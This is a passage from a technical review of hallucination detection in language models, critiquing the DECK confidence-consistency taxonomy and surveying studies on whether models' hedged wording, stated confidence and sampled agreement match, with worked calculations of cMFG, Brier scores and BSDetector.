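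Picking the best score separately for each combination also changes what the cells mean. For Llama on TriviaQA, "consistent" means that the samples don't contradict the answer. For GPT-4o and Gemini on PopQA, it means that the texts have a high cosine similarity, which contradictory answers can also have. The Drift cell can therefore differ in size between two models because the measure changed.

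### The four cells in one set of answers

The number of answers in each cell can be calculated from the totals Chauhan reports for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. Of the 500 answers, the consistency score flagged 200, the token score flagged 211, and exactly one of the two scores flagged 115. The number flagged by both is therefore (200 + 211 − 115)/2 = 148. These answers make up the Confabulation cell, and the other three counts follow by subtraction. The same arithmetic works for the 205 wrong answers and for the GPT-4o judge's verdicts on them.

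| Cell | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Wrong answers the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 52 | 23 | 44% | 16 |
| Entrenched | 237 | 35 | 15% | 4 |
| Confabulation | 148 | 119 | 80% | 100 |
| Knotted | 63 | 28 | 44% | 17 |
| All | 500 | 205 | 41% | 137 |

The token score passed 289 answers (Drift and Entrenched together), and 58 of them were wrong. The consistency score flagged 23 of those errors (40%), which make up the wrong answers in Drift, but it also flagged 29 correct answers. That is a useful gain, but 44% of Drift answers were wrong, hardly more than the 41% for all answers. When only one score raised a warning, the answer was about as likely to be wrong as the average answer. Most errors were in Confabulation, where either score alone would have caught them.

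Of the 237 answers in the Entrenched cell, 202 were correct. A model should be confident and consistent when it knows the answer, so the name fits only the wrong answers in the cell. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports the same tendency for financial questions. Of Qwen3-8B's answers, 82% were the same in all eight samples and 19% were both unanimous and wrong, so about three in four unanimous answers were right.

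DECK relies on an independent judge to catch Entrenched errors, but the judge, GPT-4o, flagged only 4 of the 35, compared with 84% of Confabulation errors. (The figure of 4 can be derived from either of two sets of totals, the judge's disagreements with the consistency score or its disagreements with the token score.) GPT-4o may have learned the same falsehoods as Llama.

Some of the 35 may also be correct answers that were graded as wrong. Chauhan's program marked an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer as a string, ignoring articles, capitalization and punctuation. A correct answer in another form, such as "USA" for "United States", would count as wrong. Correct answers tend to be confident and repeated, so these grading mistakes would tend to fall in the Entrenched cell, and a good judge would not flag them. Checking the 35 answers by hand would show which explanation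 is right.

### Disagreements with the judge

Chauhan's main test of the taxonomy uses the judge because, unlike the other two scores, it plays no part in defining the cells. If $H$ is the set of wrong answers, the test computes the share on which two detectors disagree:

$$C_H(A,B) = \frac{\text{wrong answers flagged by exactly one of } A \text{ and } B}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

It then looks at which cells these answers are in. Chauhan acknowledges that comparing the consistency score with the token score this way tests nothing, because an answer that only one of them flags is in Drift or Knotted by definition. But the judge could disagree with the consistency score in any cell. If the taxonomy is right, most of those disagreements should be in Entrenched and Knotted, where the samples repeat and the consistency score can't help.

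Llama's answers to PopQA fit this pattern well, with 72% of the disagreements in the Entrenched and Knotted cells. The TriviaQA results are mixed. Of the 47 disagreements, 21 were in those two cells, and the other 26 were errors that the consistency score flagged and the judge passed.

The pattern often reverses for the stronger models. On TriviaQA, 53% of the disagreements for GPT-4o were in Drift. Confabulation accounted for 70% of the disagreements for GPT-4o on PopQA and about 80% for Gemini on TriviaQA. Samples vary in both cells, so the consistency score flagged all of these errors, and a disagreement means the judge missed them.

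Chauhan interprets some of these results the opposite way, describing Confabulation on PopQA as the cell where a judge can help and consistency cannot, which conflicts with the paper's own definitions. Chauhan also counts disagreements in Confabulation as expected, on the grounds that the judge may differ from the consistency score there. If disagreements in any cell support the taxonomy, the test can hardly fail.

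By the definitions, the GPT-4o result on TriviaQA is good evidence for sampling. The judge and the consistency score disagreed about 30 of GPT-4o's 98 wrong answers. Sixteen of these 30 were in Drift, meaning the token score and the judge both passed them and only the disagreement between samples flagged them.

### Do known kinds of question land in the right cells?

Another test takes its labels from the question sets rather than from a score. Chauhan predicted which cells four kinds of question would fall into, then counted the answers.

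| Kind of question | Predicted cell | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (SelfAware, 500) | Entrenched | 62.0% | 71.8% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial (HaluEval, 500) | Entrenched or Knotted | 58.0% | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| Famous subject (PopQA, 45) | Entrenched | 86.7% | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Obscure subject (PopQA, 115) | Confabulation | 50.4% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

In all twelve cases, the largest cell was the predicted one or one of the predicted pair. Each row has a problem, however, so this support is weaker than it appears.

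Chauhan divided the PopQA questions by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets in a month. There were 45 questions about famous subjects, 115 about obscure ones and 339 in between. These groups include all 499 questions in the set, so the shares include correct answers, which are usually in the Entrenched cell, as the TriviaQA counts show.

GPT-4o answered 69.6% of the PopQA questions correctly. At that rate, it would have answered correctly for about 31 of the 45 famous subjects, and its Entrenched cell held 30 answers. The same estimate for Gemini is 29 correct answers, and its cell held 24. All the answers in both cells could therefore be correct. Llama's overall accuracy was 38.3%, so the 39 answers in its cell could all be correct only if it was much more accurate on famous subjects than on the rest, which is plausible but not certain.

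The row for obscure subjects has the same weakness in reverse, because models make more mistakes on harder questions and most mistakes are in Confabulation anyway. Chauhan notes that the test doesn't control for correctness and that using only wrong answers would be stricter. The famous subjects differed clearly from the middle group only for Llama.

**HaluEval.** The prediction is easy to satisfy because it covers two of the four cells. Llama's answers fell in Entrenched or Knotted 60% of the time on ordinary TriviaQA questions and 58% of the time on the supposedly adversarial ones, with thresholds set separately for each set of questions.

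The label "adversarial" is also doubtful. *HaluEval* (2023) used ChatGPT to invent wrong answers and select the most plausible, to test whether models could recognise them as false. *CHORD* (2026) uses the same data but hides the invented answer from the model and needs it only for evaluation. Since the invented answer is the adversarial part, a model that only answers the question never sees anything adversarial.

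The grading may also be faulty. According to *CHORD*, each item has a right answer and an invented one in separate fields, but the version Chauhan used has a single answer field. If that field contains the invented answer for some items, correct answers to those items would be marked wrong and appear as Entrenched errors. GPT-4o's accuracy of 29.8%, compared with 80.4% on TriviaQA, is consistent with this, though harder questions could also lower accuracy.

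About nine in ten answers to the SelfAware questions were wrong, so correct answers can't explain the result. The problem is the consistency score. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the procedure chose the exact match rate, which is the share of samples identical to the original answer (CVS Health's toolkit documentation, *Exact Match Rate*). Its AUROC was only 0.499, but every other consistency score did worse.

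No sample repeated the original answer word for word, so the exact match rate was 0 on every question. No threshold can separate answers that all have the same score. The classification rule counts any score at or above the threshold as consistent, so it put all 500 answers in the two "repeated" cells even though they had the lowest possible consistency.

Chauhan calls the 28% to 29% of answers in Knotted an artefact of this constant score. But the 71% to 72% in Entrenched come from the same score, and only the token score separates the two groups. The result is therefore not evidence that these two models repeat their answers. It isn't evidence that their answers vary either, since two sentences with the same meaning rarely match exactly.

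Llama's 62% is more informative because its consistency score measured non-contradiction, but a high score still shows only that the samples didn't conflict. The answers about the plague in Athens also rarely contradicted each other, though they had little in common. Separately, the detectors did about as badly as guessing on these questions, a finding that doesn't depend on the cells.

### Thresholds that need the right answers

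Computing Youden's J, or the AUROC used to select the two scores, requires knowing which answers are right, so anyone using DECK has to grade a sample of answers first. Fitting the thresholds to the same answers they then classify could make the cells look better separated than they are.

Chauhan tested this by dividing each set of answers into five parts and classifying each part with thresholds from the other four. The largest cell stayed the same in 11 of the 12 rows of the previous test. The exception was Llama on HaluEval, where Entrenched fell from 35.8% to 30.6% and Confabulation rose from 31.6% to 38.4%. Agreement between each answer's old and new cells ranged from a kappa of 0.70 to 0.96. The overall results are thus fairly robust to the choice of data, but a cell's share can change by up to 12 percentage points.

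Changing the criterion for choosing thresholds matters more. Chauhan also tried thresholds that maximise F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct. The largest cell then stayed the same in only 4 of 12 rows. When a model gets 70% of its answers wrong, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.82. No other threshold did better on HaluEval and SelfAware, so the method labelled every answer to those questions a Confabulation. This known weakness of F1 is a good reason to prefer Youden's J, but it also shows that the cells depend on the method, not just on the data.

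The paper's abstract proposes re-estimating the cell shares from time to time to detect changes, which it calls "label-free drift monitoring". A company could keep its old thresholds and investigate any sudden change in the shares, but it could not tell from the shares alone whether the model's answers had got better or worse. If the Entrenched cell grows, the model may be repeating more falsehoods or answering more questions correctly.

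### Other ways to divide the errors

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by disagreement alone. It sampled three answers per question and called an error "Ghost" if the same wrong answer appeared at least twice and "Flickering" if all three answers differed. As one would expect, disagreement detected Flickering errors well (AUROC 0.80 to 0.96) and Ghost errors about as well as guessing or worse (0.34 to 0.55).

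Unlike Chauhan, they treat this result as circular. To try to avoid the circularity, they kept the groups fixed and measured disagreement in two other ways, by the words the full responses share and by the similarity of their embeddings. The gap in AUROC between the two kinds of error shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but stayed positive for all four models and all three question sets. These measures are only partly independent of the groups because they still compare samples with each other.

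Darshan and colleagues ran a stricter test on two diffusion language models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, which fill in a whole text over many steps rather than writing left to right. They trained a detector on how each answer took shape within a single run, without information from other samples. Ghost errors were still harder to detect, by 0.09 to 0.12 for LLaDA on all three question sets. They were also harder to detect for Dream, but the difference was statistically significant on only one set. So repeated errors seem to resemble correct answers in other ways besides being repeated, at least in these two small models.

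The same study shows that a question can fall into different cells for different models. Both diffusion models were wrong on the same 347 questions. LLaDA's error was Ghost and Dream's was Flickering on 181 of these, and the reverse was true on 17. A company that replaces its model would therefore have to classify its questions again.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the "repeated" half of the grid can be for more recent models. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) on seven kinds of task, with ten samples per question on most of them. Among wrong answers, the share for which all samples fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero for these answers. The 99% figure may be inflated, because they group answers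 by cosine similarity and the financial texts contain names that are easy to confuse.

They also checked whether token scores could catch these errors, and so how many were Knotted and how many were Entrenched. Depending on the task, between 21% and 56% of wrong answers had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer. A useless score would give 50%, so token confidence helped a good deal on some tasks and not at all on others.

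Confidence and disagreement do not show why an error happened. *HACK* (2025) classifies errors by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, instead of by disagreement. It singles out errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer correctly under other conditions. DECK would probably place such an error in its Entrenched cell, together with errors caused by missing knowledge. The remedies differ, because a better prompt may be enough when the model has the knowledge, while a model that lacks it has to retrieve the answer from an outside source.

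HACK also defines high certainty by a threshold, but such sharp boundaries may not generalize. Ghosh and colleagues predicted in advance that mismatches between a model's stated and measured confidence would fall into distinct quadrants, but the pattern did not replicate across models and question sets.

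## Does a model's stated certainty match its own disagreement?

A model that gives 1961 in half of its samples and other years in the rest could write "probably 1961". The user would then learn about the disagreement from a single answer. This only works if the model's wording becomes less certain as its answers vary more.

### Faithful uncertainty

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure the match. They split a response into claims and give each claim $A$ two scores between 0 and 1. *Decisiveness* is how sure the claim sounds, defined as the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone. *Intrinsic confidence* is the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. The *faithfulness* of a response with $n$ claims is one minus the mean absolute gap between the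 two:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A} \left|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\right|$$

Suppose a model writes "Harker & Sons built the bridge. Work probably began in 1961." In the invented example used earlier, every sample names Harker & Sons, so the first claim has a confidence of 1. It has no hedge, so its decisiveness is also 1. Half of the samples give 1961, so the second claim has a confidence of 0.5, and a reader might take "probably" to mean 0.7. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, and the faithfulness is 0.9. Without "probably", the second gap would be 0.5 and the faithfulness 0.75. Unnecessary hedging also lowers faithfulness, because "probably Harker & Sons" would have a gap of 0.3.

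The first claim gets a perfect score even though Harker & Sons is the wrong firm in that example, because faithfulness compares the wording with the model's other answers, not with the facts. Yona and colleagues chose this definition because a model can in principle access its own uncertainty but may be unable to tell which of its beliefs are false. A decisive answer from a faithful model therefore means that the model would probably give the same answer again, so users can learn from its wording about errors that vary across samples but not about errors the model repeats.

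Researchers tested three sizes of Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model gave one answer by always picking the most probable token, then 20 sampled answers for comparison. Gemini Ultra extracted the claims, rated their decisiveness and judged which samples contradicted them. On 100 examples, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

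With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged any of their answers, although their samples varied. Even the most consistent model had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA.

### Averaging over confidence levels

Average faithfulness is a poor way to compare models because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence. If its samples agree 90% of the time, it scores 0.9 without expressing any uncertainty. Yona and colleagues correct for this with *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten equal bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands. The band that includes 15% confidence therefore counts as much as the band that includes 95%, however few answers it contains.

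A model that is always decisive gets a cMFG of 0.5, and so does one that switches at random between full certainty and full doubt. Researchers therefore treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, although other strategies that ignore confidence score higher. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$ and all the bands are filled, the score is $1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(d^2 + (1-d)^2\right)$.

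| Wording, whatever the confidence | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always decisive (1.0) | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| "Probably" in every answer (0.7) | 0.71 |
| Always halfway (0.5) | 0.75 |

With an ordinary prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, as expected of models that never hedge. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but a program that added "probably" to every answer would score about the same. Yona and colleagues provide better evidence by plotting decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, where they found only a weak correlation. The models sometimes hedged when their answers were consistent and sounded certain when their answers varied.

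Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They don't name the models or give a source for this range, which is almost identical to the 0.51 to 0.70 in the 2024 tests. Their range is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Prompting models to hedge

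*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of 16 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, on ten question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, they often sounded almost fully certain even when their answers varied widely, and their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. When they were asked, using the best of several simple prompts for each question set, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

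The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions to use as system prompts for the tested models. The most effective kind described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. As a control, the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept the phrases. The table gives the cMFG on PopQA for prompts written by GPT-4o.

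| Model | Simple request | Phrases only | Phrases and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The phrases alone account for 46% to 84% of the improvement. A model could score 0.75 by always sounding half sure, and none of these scores is higher, so they don't show that the models hedged on the answers they were less confident in. A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence would be a better test. Liu and colleagues report one for the simpler prompts, comparing averages across question sets, and it was statistically significant for only 2 of the 16 models.

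Some of the scores are also too low for all ten confidence bands to have contained answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 0.00 on one question set with no special prompt, and Tulu 3 70B, an open model, got 0.13 on another. If every band contains answers, even a model that hedges exactly when it should be decisive and is decisive exactly when it should hedge gets at least about 0.2. The averages across question sets include these low scores.

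The confidence scores have a different problem because the 20 comparison answers came from beam search instead of independent sampling. Liu and colleagues counted each text equally, whatever its probability, so the share that agrees with a claim doesn't estimate how often a fresh answer would agree. The finding that models overstate their certainty probably still holds, because models that almost never hedge will overstate it under any measure that shows their answers vary.

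### Why reasoning models seem to understate

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, often found the opposite. They tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They split the reasoning into steps at blank lines, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive each step sounded, and compared the rating with three confidence signals:

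- A *hidden-state signal* averages the probabilities of the written tokens, using the hidden states to select tokens related to the previous step and carrying some confidence over from earlier steps.
- A *token signal* measures how sharply the model's next-token probabilities are concentrated.
- A *sampling signal* restarts the model after the preceding steps, draws ten continuations and counts the share consistent with the original step.

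The table gives averages for DeepSeek-R1-8B (a small model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1) and QwQ-32B over five question sets, ranging from legal reasoning to olympiad mathematics.

| Model | Decisiveness | Hidden-state signal | Token signal | Sampling signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Gani and colleagues report that, for the first two signals, the models understated their confidence more often than they overstated it. On the sampling signal, DeepSeek-R1-8B on average expressed slightly more confidence than its samples justified, while QwQ-32B expressed less.

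This study's results differ from *MetaFaith*'s partly because it rated the models' reasoning, where reasoning models often question and correct themselves, whereas *MetaFaith* rated the claims in answers. Training on reasoning seems to cause this habit. After other researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, its decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while the hidden-state signal rose from 0.84 to 0.89. A model can write "wait, maybe not" several times and then state its conclusion as fact, so it could understate its confidence while reasoning and overstate it in the answer.

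The signals are also calculated differently. The hidden-state signal is an average over tokens, so it stays high even when the one word that decides the meaning is uncertain, as in the railway bridge example. The token signal has no natural scale. It is the mean negative logarithm of the five highest token probabilities, divided by 8, a number the researchers chose to fit the range they observed. If the top token has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, the signal is only 0.46. Dividing by 10 instead would lower QwQ-32B's average from 0.69 to roughly 0.56, below its decisiveness, which would turn the understatement into overstatement.

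The sampling signal is closer to the one in *MetaFaith*, but it keeps the earlier steps fixed. If a model chooses one of two methods at random in its first step and then carries it out reliably, its final answers may conflict half of the time, yet every step after the first will look consistent.

These findings are compatible because they concern different texts and different kinds of confidence. The best-supported conclusion is that neither the wording of answers nor the wording of reasoning closely follows sampled agreement. Across whole reasoning texts, Gani and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.10 between decisiveness and the sampling signal. The correlation between decisiveness and the token signal was 0.63, perhaps because hesitant wording and less predictable wording tend to occur together.

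They also replaced cMFG with a version that avoids empty bands by covering only the model's own range of confidence. Their scores of 0.65 to 0.79 are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones. If a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 0.9, constant wording with a decisiveness of 0.75 would score about 0.93 on this version. The phrase-and-self-awareness prompt from *MetaFaith* barely changed the reasoning models' average scores, although it improved their accuracy.

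### Does "probably" have a fixed meaning?

A model might use hedges consistently but not the way people do. If it wrote "perhaps" only when nine in ten samples agreed, a human reader would think it less confident than it was, but someone who knew this pattern could still infer its confidence. The scores above would count this as a failure because they are based on how people interpret each phrase.

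Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each hedge a model uses corresponds to a consistent level of agreement across its sampled responses. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. For each model and question set, they defined a hedge's meaning as the average sampled agreement of all the sentences in which the model used it. They then checked how well that average predicted the agreement of individual sentences with the same hedge.

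The meanings of words like "likely" held fairly well for new questions from the same set, where the mean error was between 0.08 and 0.16. On other question sets, the mean error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who learned what GPT-5 means by "likely" on trivia would often be misled on another kind of question.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors (0.08 and 0.12), but this may not mean that it hedges well. The meanings of its hedges barely differed, with a standard deviation of about 8% of their mean, so they are easy to predict but give the user little information.

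Most models kept their hedges in a similar order across question sets, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13. But the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. Leaving it out reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it made no difference for Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, the presence of a hedge seems to be more informative than the choice of hedge.

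### Three ways of asking for confidence

Asking a model directly for a confidence rating avoids having to interpret hedges, but the result depends on the form of the request. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in the study that provided the question-words control for probes. They recorded their hypotheses and pass marks in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a prediction. Each of their five Qwen2.5 models answered 500 questions from each of six sets: two from PopQA (popular and obscure subjects), SimpleQA (hard factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), and two from MATH (easy and hard competition problems).

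For every question, they asked for confidence in three formats:

- **A number** from 0 to 100.
- **A label**, one of five from "certain" to "no idea".
- **A choice** between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

If the numbers, labels and choices all measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions similarly. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 for every pair, but found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

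The confidence scores are part of the problem, because 87% of them were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to rank by. They also conflict with the models' choices to answer or pass. A model with a probability $p$ of being right gains $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ exceeds two thirds. But the models passed 27% of the time when they gave a confidence of 90 or more. The labels were also only weakly linked to the choices, so the crowded number scale isn't the only cause.

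Stated confidence was only weakly related to the model's internal signs of disagreement either. Across all test questions, stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.09 with a probe trained to predict disagreement. Sampled agreement matched the probe moderately well in most combinations of model and question set.

The study also measured how early in the computation a probe can predict disagreement. In the planned test at five depths, disagreement became predictable earlier for factual questions than for reasoning questions, by 14% of the model's layers, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.052 on a stricter test). A follow-up at 21 depths found a clearer difference. Predictions became useful after 7% of the layers for factual questions and 28% for reasoning questions. The gap came mainly from GSM8K, since disagreement on the hard MATH problems also became predictable early. Disagreement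 showed no clear tendency to become predictable earlier in larger models, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

### Calibration error and resolution

Ghosh and colleagues predicted that sampled agreement would be the best calibrated of the three signals and stated confidence the worst. They measured calibration with *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the planned test, the errors were 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, too close to tell apart. But that test used partly different questions for each signal. On the 842 questions that had all three signals, agreement had about twice the error of stated confidence.

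Calibration error can make an uninformative score look good, however. The *Brier score* also measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Allan Murphy showed in 1973, in work on weather forecasting, that it splits into three parts. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with confidence $f_k$, $a_k$ their accuracy, and $\bar a$ the accuracy of all the answers. Then

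$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1 - \bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so it should be low. Resolution measures how far each confidence group's accuracy is from the overall average, so it should be high. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so it is the same for every score applied to the same answers.

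Suppose a model gets half of its answers right. One score gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, so its reliability and resolution are both 0 and its Brier score is 0.25. A second score gives half of the answers a confidence of 1, and 80% of these are right. It gives the rest a confidence of 0, and 20% of these are right. Its reliability is 0.2² = 0.04 and its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20. The second score is overconfident in both directions, but unlike the first, it helps a user decide which answers to check.

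The three signals in the study differ in the same way. On the 842 questions, the models were right 28% of the time, which makes the uncertainty term 0.202.

| Signal | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampled agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

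Sampled agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, and this more than made up for its worse calibration. Ten samples can give only a coarse score, often near 0 or 1, which probably explains the calibration error. Rescaling can reduce that kind of error, but if it keeps the scores in the same order, it can't make them much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed near the average accuracy. The researchers had already adjusted the labels to fit accuracy within each combination of model and question set, and in 9 of the 10 combinations the adjusted confidence never exceeded 0.50. Some of stated confidence's resolution probably comes from this adjustment, because it gives higher values on easier question sets. If so, stated confidence is even worse at separating right from wrong answers within a single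 question set than the table suggests. The result covers small models from one family, and only 10 of the study's 30 combinations had all three signals.

### Quadrants that didn't replicate

The same adjustment undermined the prediction that mismatches between stated and measured confidence would fall into distinct quadrants, similar to DECK's four cells. With a threshold of 0.5 for both scores, Ghosh and colleagues found that 90 of 831 answers had low stated confidence and high measured confidence, while only 9 had the reverse.

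Stated confidence never rose above 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, so the "high stated confidence" quadrants were almost empty by construction. The 90 cases of understatement and 9 of overstatement are therefore weaker evidence of a strong tendency to understate than they appear. All 90 came from two combinations, and all 9 came from one.

Without the threshold, the average gap between stated confidence and agreement was −0.006. That doesn't show the two match on individual questions, since two scores fitted to the same accuracy will have similar averages. The researchers had also expected features of the question, such as its length or whether it contained digits, to explain the mismatches. Some features were associated with particular quadrants in the pooled data, but no feature was associated with a quadrant within any single combination. The features probably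 just indicated which question set a question came from.

Ghosh and colleagues planned to test whether training a model to follow instructions changes how well its stated confidence matches its measured confidence. They could not make the comparison because the 7B model without this training used essentially two labels, "certain" and "no idea".

### Training models to state what sampling reveals

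If prompts don't produce a good match, training might. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to state a number that reflects the spread of its own samples. Their method has three stages:

1. Sample several answers to each training question at temperature 1, represent each as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and compute the entropy of their similarity matrix, as in kernel language entropy.
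2. Convert the entropy $s$ into a probability of error $u^* = \sigma(As + B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants $A$ and $B$ come from separate questions with known answers. This is *Platt scaling*.
3. Show the model a question with an answer it gave earlier, have it reason about its uncertainty and state a probability of error $u$, and reward it with $1 - \max(0.05, |u - u^*|)$.

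If the target is 0.55, a model that states 0.50 gets the maximum reward of 0.95, and one that states 0.10 gets 0.55. After training, the model can give its estimate without further sampling.

The table compares this method with the untrained model, the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning, and a version whose reward used the Brier score and the correctness of each answer. The first three columns cover trivia and search questions like those in training. The last two cover GSM8K math problems, which were not in the training data.

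| Method | Calibration error | AUROC | Correlation with target | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.03 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.17 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Trained on correctness | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.52 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Trained on entropy | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.67 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The untrained model's stated uncertainty had almost no correlation with its entropy, and training raised the correlation to 0.67. Models trained either way separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but training on entropy gave much better calibration, particularly on mathematics. The comparison doesn't include the sampled entropy, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the model loses by estimating the entropy instead of measuring it.

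The target depends on the question, not on the answer shown, so if nine samples give 1961 and one gives 1958, the model learns to state the same uncertainty for both answers. When the model repeats the same error across samples, the entropy is near zero, so the target uncertainty is low even though the answer is wrong. Platt scaling keeps the target from falling to zero. If 15% of the unanimous answers in the scaling data are wrong, a well-fitted curve will teach the model to state an error probability of about 15% for all unanimous answers.

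The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues describes a difficulty with any such training. The right level of uncertainty depends on what the model knows, and training can change what it knows, so labels made in advance become outdated. Jenane and colleagues avoid much of this by training a small add-on to the model, which the software can leave off until the model has answered, so the answers and their spread stay the same.

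The second difficulty is that a model may learn superficial rules, such as expressing doubt whenever a question mentions an obscure person. The correlation of 0.67 doesn't rule this out, since Ghosh and colleagues found that the words of a factual question alone predict disagreement surprisingly well. A stricter test would compare the trained model with a predictor that uses only those words. Another would change the model's knowledge of a subject, keep the question the same, and check whether its stated uncertainty changes too.

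## Does combining confidence with disagreement detect errors better?

A score that uses both confidence and disagreement usually detects errors better than either signal alone, though often only slightly. Researchers have added the two signals, multiplied them, and shown a model its own conflicting answers so it can choose between them. The benefit depends on how informative each signal is, which varies a lot between models.

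### Adding the signals

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, describe a weighted sum called BSDetector. It needs only the text of a model's answers:

1. The model answers the question at temperature 0. This is the answer to be scored.
2. The model answers five more times at temperature 1, with an instruction to explain its reasoning before it answers.
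3. An entailment model compares each of the five samples with the first answer, using the non-contradiction score described earlier. Entailment models are unreliable on one-word answers, so exact matching counts for 20% of each comparison. The average over the samples is the consistency score $O$.
4. The model judges twice whether its first answer is correct, with 1 point for "correct", 0 for "incorrect" and 0.5 for "not sure". The average is the self-assessment $S$.

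The combined confidence is

$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The third column shows BSDetector without the instruction to explain the reasoning in step 2.

| Questions | Agreement, ordinary prompt | Self-assessment | BSDetector, no reasoning in samples | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
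| CSQA (common sense) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

Combining the signals accounts for only part of the improvement. On GSM8K, the combined score barely beats self-assessment alone when the samples don't include reasoning, and most of the gain comes from using step-by-step samples. GPT-3.5's first answers were right on only 47% of these problems, so BSDetector was partly checking quick answers against step-by-step ones. The comparison also doesn't include step-by-step agreement without self-assessment, so it isn't clear how much self-assessment adds.

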